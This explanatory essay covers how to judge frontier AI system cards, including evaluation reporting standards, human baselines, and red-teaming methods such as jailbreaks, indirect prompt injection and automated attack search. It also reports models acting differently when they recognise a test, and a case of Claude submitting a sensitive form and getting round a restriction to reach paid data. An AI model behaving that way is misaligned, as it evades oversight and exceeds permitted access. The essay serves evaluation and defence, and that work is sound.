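# How to judge a frontier AI system card: adversarial testing, scoped evaluations and do-not-use conditions

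## What is a system card, and what does it add to a governance file?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes when it releases a model, describing the tests it ran before release, the results, the protections it placed around the model and the uses it allows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish system cards for their frontier models, which are their most capable ones.

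Organisations read system cards to help them decide whether to use a model. Suppose a hospital group wants a model to draft letters to patients. Whoever approves this will get most of the evidence about the model from the company that sells it. The hospital's staff can try the product on a few hundred letters, but they can't inspect its training, switch off its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, or test its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. For that information they depend on the system card, and the company that wrote it also chose the tests and ran most of them.

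### The model card

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. They argued that people learned of systematic errors too late. For example, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and other researchers went on to demonstrate disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with such systems gave buyers very little warning.

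The proposed card has nine headings. Model details cover the maker, date and version. Intended use names the tasks and users the model was developed for, and the uses the developers consider out of scope. The out-of-scope list was modelled on warning labels for food and toys. Today's do-not-use condition comes from that list, and states a use, user group or setting for which the developer advises against the model. Factors are whatever might change performance, such as the group of people concerned, the camera or microphone, or poor light. The developer lists the factors that matter and the factors it measured, and explains any difference between the two lists. Metrics cover the choice of measure, the cut-off points and the uncertainty. Evaluation data identifies the test sets, and training data gives the same details for the training sets where the developer can share them. Quantitative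 analyses give results for each factor separately and for combinations such as age with sex. Ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations, cover any remaining concerns, including groups missing from the test data.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card reports four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, by age and sex. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for the other groups, which a single average would have hidden. A second card compares two versions of a program that scores the toxicity of online comments. Version 1 did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms more evenly, so a card applies to only one version of a model.

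Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the usefulness and accuracy of a card depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the card.

### From the model to the system

A smile detector does one thing, so a reader can judge it more or less on its own. Most products combine several models with other software. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers that help to flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another. A card on the classifier alone would leave out most of what matters about either system. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a card that describes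 the components, how they interact and what data they use, and Meta tried the idea on Instagram's feed ranking. The term did not yet have a fixed meaning. In the same year, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used it for the scorecard of an audit with 56 criteria.

The present meaning of "system card" comes mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023). OpenAI looked at the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring, and added a search for dangerous abilities. More than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry to law, probed the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, did a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the answer was "probably not yet". OpenAI compared an early version with few protections to the launch version, and excluded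 image capabilities and custom fine-tuning (further training for a customer's purpose). Its current cards follow the same plan at greater length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and threat modelling.

Anthropic's newest release shows how a system differs from its underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos, which has looser protections in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters stop a request, a different model writes the reply, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.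 A Fable customer therefore sometimes reads the output of a model that this release's card does not describe. A card about the underlying model alone would leave out the access rules, the filters and the substitute models.

A document's name doesn't reliably show what it covers. Google still calls its documents "model cards", though their standard headings now include adversarial testing. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that several developers' documents differed greatly in breadth and depth. Meta gave the share of training data from each source for its LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of public data. The agency wrote that such unevenness makes it hard for readers to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

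### The basic terms

An evaluation of a model consists of tasks, a scoring rule and a result. One evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, and the score is the share of attacks in which the model refuses to give unsafe help. A score means little without a baseline, which is a result to compare it with, such as that of an earlier model or of human experts. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability with tools, careful instructions and repeated attempts.

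A model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic found signs of this more often in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and acknowledges that it makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A system card's threat model states who might cause harm, with what skill and access, and by what route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon from people who want to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help with the known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

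Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a model or its protections fail. A shopkeeper does something similar by asking a friend to try to steal from the shelves. If the friend tries twenty times and succeeds three times, the attack success rate is 15%. That rate depends on the friend's skill and on what the shopkeeper counts as theft.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they also put safeguards around it, such as filters, access limits and monitoring, which leave the model itself unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists the two separately, with safety training as a model-level measure and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and adjustable network access as product-level measures. To interpret a test result, a reader has to know which protections were in place. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak evaluations, which use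 prompts designed to get round refusals, without the finished product's safeguards, so the scores measure only the model's own resistance.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. A test of one checkpoint does not cover later changes, just as a lawyer's approval of a draft contract does not cover later edits. The outside experts on GPT-4 worked with early versions and with precursors of the launch version, while OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023.

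### When the developer attacks its own model

Much of the red teaming in a system card is self-red-teaming, in which the developer runs or commissions attacks on its own model and reports them itself.

A system card's great advantage is that the developer has access that outside testers lack. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested how well a variant with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A tester who has only the public product may get a refusal, which shows that the model was unwilling but not how capable it is. Developers also know what went into the training. OpenAI used attacker models to train Astra to resist jailbreaks, and held back others to generate half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test, to see whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. An outsider could not have designed that comparison,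 because they would not know which attackers had been used in training.

But the company that writes the card also has an interest in the result, since a bad finding can delay a launch or cost sales. That interest matters even if nobody falsifies anything, because the company decides whom to invite, which attacks to try, when to stop and what to print. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-4 card that its choice of experts favoured people with higher education and ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they probed the model. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes criticism from two of the testers. The Alignment Research Center called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", and Aviv Ovadya concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough".

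Developers publish some unwelcome findings about their own models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These admissions deserve some credit, but a reader cannot tell how many findings a developer left out.

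The problem is smaller when an external evaluator, a person or body outside the developer, tests the model or checks the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

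### What goes into the governance file

A governance file is the set of records that an organisation keeps to justify releasing, buying or using an AI system. For the hospital group and its letters, the file might look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | What the developer tested, on which version, and what it found |
| Safety framework | Developer | Its published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards |
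| Buyer's own tests | Hospital | How often the letters contain errors, with its own patients, languages and software |
| Contract | Both | Data handling, notice of model changes, liability |
| Risk decision | Hospital | Who approved which use, on what grounds and until when |
| Incident records | Both | What has gone wrong since |

The card provides information for several of the other records. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, a paper by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat, statements of intended use help an adopter see where its own plans would create risk, and performance results help it decide where a person must check the output. Known limitations indicate where to add a filter or a human check. The paper compares a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. When the hospital connects the model to patient records, it builds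 part of the surrounding system, and no developer has tested that part.

The hospital can learn some things only from the developer, and will normally look for them in the system card: how the model behaved before safeguards were added, which checkpoints the developer tested, what its monitors caught during internal use, and why it placed the model below a danger threshold. Some developers are now legally required to disclose part of this. But the hospital cannot use the card to predict how many of its letters will contain a mistake. OpenAI warns that the error rates on Astra's main safety benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic", because it built those tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The hospital also cannot use the card to determine whether a wrong letter is a nuisance or a danger to the patient who receives it, which is a judgement for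 its own risk decision.

Cards also change after publication, so a governance file needs dated copies. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log between 9 and 29 September 2026. One corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after a misconfigured test. A hospital relying on a saved copy of the original 3 September card would have had the wrong health scores.

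Other findings never reach the card. Anthropic issues a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on model behaviour in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues claim by claim that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and lists the argument's limitations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but a buyer who plans to let the model fill in forms would want that report in the file.

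### Completeness and the quality of evidence

A system card can contain every item a reader expects and still support its claims poorly. Completeness, which is the number of expected items present, is therefore separate from the quality of evidence, which is how well the tests support the developer's conclusions. A legal duty to include a section, or a published score that counts sections, ensures completeness at most.

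According to extracts that thezvi quotes from the biology chapter of the Mythos 5.2 card, teams of specialists worked on research problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5. On one problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model stays below its higher biological threshold. thezvi agrees, but he asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, a reader can follow the measurements but not see how they support the verdict. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi raised a more basic doubt about an OpenAI card from April 2026. He was "very not confident" that the tests would have detected new dangerous capabilities if the model had acquired them.

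The 2018 smile detector card has the opposite problem. It would fail nearly every line of a checklist for a present-day system card because it has no red teaming, safeguards or threat model. But its few numbers come with confidence intervals and a public test set, so anyone with a copy of the program could rerun the test.

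## What must a card say about each evaluation?

Suppose a system card says only that "the model scored 62% on a biology test." Readers can't interpret that score without knowing how experts do on the same test. If experts average 85%, the model knows less than they do, but if they average 40%, it may be able to give dangerous advice.

STREAM, a reporting standard meant to prevent entries like this one, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups. Three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people score two real cards with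 a near-final version to test whether the wording was clear enough for them to agree.

For most criteria, a card earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a whole point for meeting a fuller version. The information has to be in the card itself, even if the makers of a test have published it elsewhere, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues think a card that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise its results independently.

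### What the test measures

Under STREAM, a developer has to name the kind of attacker it is worried about, the kind of weapon, and the ability the model would have to supply. In one of the standard's sample answers, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who want to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. Their main obstacle is laboratory technique, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. A score of 62% on that test could matter a great deal for this group, because the model might supply a skill that none of them has. A model with the same score might add nothing to a state weapons programme that has its own virologists. Unless the card gives the threat model, one reader can find the score alarming and another harmless, and both can be right about the attacker they have in mind.

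The name of a test rarely shows what it measures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a reader can't tell whether these questions test factual knowledge or planning, or whether a rough summary counts as a correct answer. A score of 62% would be fairly reassuring if the questions covered facts from any textbook, but not if they covered planning an attack. One sample question with an answer would clear up much of this, and the developer could black out the pathogen's name. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the sample is typical of the test.

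The card should also give the number of questions. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it should explain how it chose that part, because a capable model can score poorly on a selection of the hardest questions.

The scoring rule can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version in which each question has one right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models with the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's card would miss the clear improvement in virology that SecureBio's results suggest.

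OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. But the card didn't include a warning that scores on an easier format might have reached their ceiling. OpenAI also used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

For evaluations with written answers, the card should give the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If another model did the grading, the card should name it and report whether the developer checked its grades against those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite Panickssery and others (2024), who found that automated graders recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously, so a model's score may depend on which grader is used.

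### Which model took the test, and how hard the testers tried

Developers often test a checkpoint from some weeks before release. Under STREAM, they have to state whether any version they tested was identical to the released one and, if none was, estimate the difference in ability. Early checkpoints are often weaker than the final model, so their scores understate its ability. But an early checkpoint can also be stronger, as was the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR received. A reader who doesn't know which checkpoint the developer tested can't tell whether the score is likely to be too low or too high.

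Safeguards have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 62 of 100 test questions correctly and refuses to answer 30. It got 89% of the 70 questions it attempted right. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers and doesn't mention them, the model seems to have moderate knowledge, but an attacker who gets round the refusals will find that it knows nearly everything on the test.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with safeguards on, to see what they achieve, and with safeguards off, to see what an attacker could reach. But testing with safeguards off does not always show the worst case. In an OpenAI card they cite, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also damages its abilities.

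The score also depends on elicitation, so a developer should describe its prompts, the tools it gave the model, any scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and carry out a task in steps), the number of attempts, and the limits on time and length. In an invented example from the STREAM paper, the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with more scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five attempts. Davidson and others (2023), cited in that paper, found that single techniques such as training a model to use tools could raise its benchmark scores to the level of much larger models.

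If a model scores 62% in one attempt without tools, a determined attacker will probably get better results from it. The attacker will probably do worse than 62% if the developer reached that score by making many attempts and using an answer key to pick the best, because the attacker won't have one.

### What the score is compared with

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. A reader could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether any of them was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder format of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model, but the overall picture is still very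 different from the one in Google's card.

Comparing each model only with the last one also risks what McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting, where every new model looks like a small step and nobody notices when the absolute level becomes a concern.

For a human baseline, the card should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and what they were paid for doing well. Experts who are rushed, bored or working outside their field will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. In another STREAM example, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, their own subject, but 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scores 62% on both topics is below the experts on the first and above them on the second. When a human baseline isn't feasible, perhaps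 because the law restricts who may see the questions, the developer should explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of specialists.

The comparison also has to account for chance. If experts average 55% and the test has 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the model's 62% runs from about 48% to 75%, so the model may be no better than the experts. With 500 questions, the interval runs from about 58% to 66%, and the model is probably ahead. The developer should also report how many times it ran the test and, in many cases, the best result as well as the average, since one dangerous answer can do harm even if the typical answer is useless.

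Finally, the card must give the score that would have changed the release decision. In STREAM's example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more, such as our 62%, is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and leads to further testing. If the card gives no such threshold, the developer can call 62% safely below its danger level, and might have said the same about 75%. This was thezvi's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card.

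It helps if the developer sets the threshold before the test and lodges it with an outside body, because it then can't change the threshold after seeing the score without saying so. Since a release decision rests on many tests, STREAM also has a criterion for reporting which combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. Other criteria in the same group cover disagreements among the staff and the time they had between getting the results and releasing the model.

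### What STREAM leaves out

The first version of STREAM doesn't cover red teaming or uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, so it doesn't apply to the team exercise in the Mythos 5.2 card. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to carry over to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but version 1 has none written for those fields. They offer only preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. An uplift study of a few days reveals little about what a novice could learn in months, and participants have to make a harmless substitute that may be easier or harder to produce than the real pathogen.

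STREAM also deliberately does not assess whether the tests are any good. A developer could get full marks for describing a test of forty school-level questions with complete candour. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a card can meet the standard with badly flawed evaluations, as long as outsiders can see the flaws, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

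### How three cards measured up

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). For most of the tests, two of them scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled the disagreements. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies and considered the objections.

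STREAM's 28 criteria count as 23 here, since several are alternatives, such as grading by people or by a model. Together, the cards met 16 of the 23 at least in part for at least one test, and only eight in full. No single card came close to that combined total. Gemini's best-reported tests met, at least in part, 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23. Reporting also varied within a card. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

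All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and each could have fixed its entry by adding figures that another company reported. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because without those results readers can't tell what the release decision depended on. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests, but neither explained in its card how different results would have combined to produce a higher risk rating.

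Reed and colleagues chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about these tests to compare. But all three cards came out before STREAM, and the companies have released several generations of models since. The comparison is a good guide to what might be missing from a card, but not to how a card from late 2026 would score.

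### Evaluation Cards

STREAM works only if developers choose to follow it. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) instead presents a public tool that gathers published results from leaderboards, developers and outside testers, and marks what is missing. The tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The tool adds four signals to the scores. The first shows whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, and the second shows how completely the benchmark is documented. The third shows whether a result came from the developer or someone else. The fourth warns when scores for the same model differ between reporters or set-ups. For example, three organisations reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a reader who saw only one of those scores would have no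 reason to doubt it.

Such checks are rarely possible, because only one organisation reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

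Some of these gaps may come from the collection rather than the original reports. The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record in the tool. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a record scored 93% and those without scored 11%. The low median therefore probably reflects missing records more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' makers.

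The tool is most useful to a buyer for finding a second measurement of a published score. It can't help much with a private test such as Anthropic's 33 weapons questions, which outsiders can't run.

Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof that its evaluations were good. A benchmark could score well while important decisions about how the testers ran it remain unpublished. The tool therefore has no grades or pass mark, although Reuel and colleagues admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading. STREAM seems more exposed to it, because its points are easy to add up and advertise.

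### Reproducible claims and confidential details

Even with a complete description, the reader must trust that the developer ran the test as described. Scientists usually deal with this by letting others repeat the work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that researchers can almost never rerun the tests behind a claim that a frontier model is safe enough to release. Researchers can usually reproduce an ordinary image-recognition result, although far less depends on it.

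They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require a list of safety claims with every paper that makes any. For each claim, the authors of the paper would state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and other components, and what remains uncertain. How strongly they could word the claim would depend on who had been able to check the evidence:

- If they publish the prompts, code and scoring rules, they can make the claim at full strength.
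- If publication would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary. They can then make a strong but qualified claim.
- If not even a panel can see the material, they may mention the result as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

The proposal covers conference papers. A NeurIPS rule wouldn't bind system cards, because developers publish those themselves without peer review. But a reader can apply the same principle to a card by giving less weight to a conclusion when nobody outside the company has seen the evidence.

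Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that developers can't safely release the most important tests. A good answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous is dangerous to publish, and so is a working method of breaking into a hospital's computers. I don't think anyone could reasonably ask a developer to include either in a system card.

A developer can still disclose a good deal. One STREAM example shows a question with the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced blacked out, but readers can still see that the model had to name genetic targets, give step-by-step laboratory procedures and explain how to check the result. Another gives the number of jailbreak techniques the testers tried (47) and the hours they spent developing them, but not the techniques themselves. The developer can show any details that must stay secret to an independent body, such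 as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. STREAM gives credit for withheld information only if the developer does this. In computer security, response teams similarly examine a newly found software flaw before anyone publishes it.

Such a statement lets the reader trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is competent and independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified and that some have ties to the companies. They propose excluding anyone who has worked with the developer in the past five years and starting with at most five papers per conference. Outside involvement also doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the results. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute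 ran its own tests. But important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

Secrecy explains only some omissions. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, its confidence interval or the date of the checkpoint tested. The expert scores missing from Google's card were already public. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold details of elicitation because they would help attackers or because they are commercially valuable. A card should state which reason applies.

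### The 62% entry rewritten

The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a strong version of the invented entry. All its details are invented too.

| The new entry | What the addition does |
|---|---|
| "We are concerned about a small group with undergraduate training in biology that tries to make a known virus." | Names the attacker. A reader who is worried about state weapons programmes knows to look elsewhere. |
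| "The test measures whether the model can find faults in virology procedures, which our advisers consider the main obstacle for such a group. It includes no virus that anyone has used as a weapon." | Connects the test to the threat and admits a gap between them. |
| "We used all 200 questions. A typical one describes a failed experiment, with the virus blacked out, and lists ten possible causes." | Shows what kind of knowledge the test requires, and that the developer didn't pick convenient questions. |
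| "The model must select every correct cause and no incorrect one." | Rules out lucky guessing. Ten options allow more than a thousand combinations. |
| "We tested the version of 3 March. The released version had another week of training and scored within one point of it on a public biology test." | Admits that the versions differ and gives a reason to think the difference is small. |
| "Filters and refusal training were off. The model declined two questions, which we marked as wrong." | Shows that refusals lowered the score by one percentage point at most. |
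| "The model had web search and one attempt at each question. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts on separate practice questions." | Shows real effort without help from the answer key. An attacker who made several attempts might do a little better. |
| "Over ten runs it averaged 62% (95% confidence interval 55% to 69%). Its best run was 66%." | Shows how far chance could have moved the result. |
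| "We paid 24 virologists with doctorates, with a bonus for high scores. They had web access and 30 minutes per question, and averaged 41% (35% to 47%) on questions in their own fields." | Provides the baseline. The experts answered only questions in their own fields, so the model's real lead may be larger. |
| "Before the test we told a government institute that a score below 25% would rule out this ability, and that a score above the experts' average would lead us to add our stronger safeguards. We have added them." | Ties the score to a decision that the developer couldn't adjust afterwards. |
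| "The institute has read all the questions and prompts. Its statement follows." | Stands in for the material that the developer can't publish. |

The score of 62% is well above the level of specialists, although it would be a mediocre mark in an exam. If the virologists had averaged 85%, the same score would have been fairly good news. A reader can also challenge the new entry, for example by doubting that written troubleshooting predicts success at a laboratory bench or by asking whether the stronger safeguards work.

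McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for all their criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. Writing the answers takes little time if the developer has done the work. But a developer can't report a baseline from virologists it never recruited, so when a card has no human baseline and doesn't explain why, the developer may never have had one.

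## What should a section on adversarial testing report?

STREAM's first version has no criteria for red teaming, and developers don't agree on what the term covers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The organisers had different goals, used different kinds of testers and followed no common format for reporting results. "Red teaming" in a system card may therefore refer to a virologist questioning the model for a week or a script sending it ten thousand stored prompts overnight.

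### Five kinds of test

In open-ended probing, experts talk to the model however they like and follow up whatever looks promising. This is the best way to find a problem that nobody had thought of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe such work as a type of "existence proof". It can show that the model is able to give a dangerous answer, but not how often it will. The results also depend heavily on the testers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, specialists explored their chosen risks in detail. Crowd workers with little time tended to stay with subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

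A fixed set of adversarial prompts lets evaluators test several models, or several versions of one model, against the same attacks. *FORTRESS* (2025) introduced a set written by human experts, with ten subcategories under three headings: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a private set of jailbreak templates. Each template is a single message, so the set doesn't test whether the model gives way over a long conversation. No fixed set can test for attacks that its makers left out, and a published set becomes less useful once developers start training on it.

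Automated attack search is more flexible. A program writes an attack, revises it based on the model's response and tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) built such a system because it found searching by hand "slow and inefficient". The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes running these adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. A program can try far more attacks than people can, but it needs a second program to recognise which ones succeed, and it misses any harm that the second program doesn't recognise. Feffer and colleagues found this weakness in exercises where language models attacked each other. The programs that scored the replies were trained on existing collections of offensive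 text, which contain only some kinds of offence.

In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders who report an attack that works. Participants bring methods and patience that the developer's staff may lack. The card can give the number and severity of valid reports, but not a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts of people who gave up. Few reports may mean that the system is hard to attack or that the reward was too small.

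The last kind tests the safeguards around the model, and it has two parts that are easy to confuse. Coverage is whether a filter catches harmful requests in ordinary wording, and robustness is whether it still catches them when someone is trying to get past it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the two in separate chapters. A reader also needs to know which harms a filter is meant to prevent. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms its filters are and aren't designed to prevent. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether a successful attack broke the filter or did something the filter was never meant to stop.

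Some cards also contain safety scores that come from none of these. Google DeepMind warns in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card that the listed results are from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". Every card with a table of safety scores should have a similar note.

### What to report about each exercise

If a system card reports that testers succeeded in 10 of 500 attempts, a reader first needs to know what the testers were trying to do. Testers may count a rude joke as a success in one exercise, but only a method for growing a pathogen in another. Feffer and colleagues found that vague goals, such as bringing out "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped vague goals would lead testers to try a wider range of things, but this didn't always happen.

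The testers' skill, access and time determine which attackers they can stand in for. Feffer and colleagues, in their list of questions for anyone planning or reporting an exercise, ask whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary. Two people with a month will do more than fifty people with an hour each, so a headcount, such as the GPT-4 card's more than 50 experts, doesn't answer that question.

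A developer can also express an attacker's effort as money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many different requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. A price is easier to use than a pass mark because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain.

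The section should report whether the filters were on during testing. If they were on, the ten successes are harmful answers that reached the user, but if they were off, the finished product might have stopped most of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card gives scores without system-level safeguards, and Astra's card does the same for jailbreaks.

An average success rate can hide weak spots. If the 500 attempts were split equally among ten subjects and all ten successes were in one of them, the success rate was 20% in that subject and zero in the rest. The average also counts a vague hint the same as a complete procedure, so the card should rate severity. Anthropic and outside partners have drafted a scale for jailbreak severity, and Google's Argon report has a section on judging severity.

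Finally, the card should say what the developer fixed and what happened when testers attacked the fixed version. Retesting matters because an old attack can still work on a newer model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a publicly available jailbreak developed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A retest should also include attacks that the developer didn't use when making the fix. Otherwise, a fix that blocks only particular prompts could pass while the underlying weakness remains.

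An entry with all this information can be short. The following one is invented:

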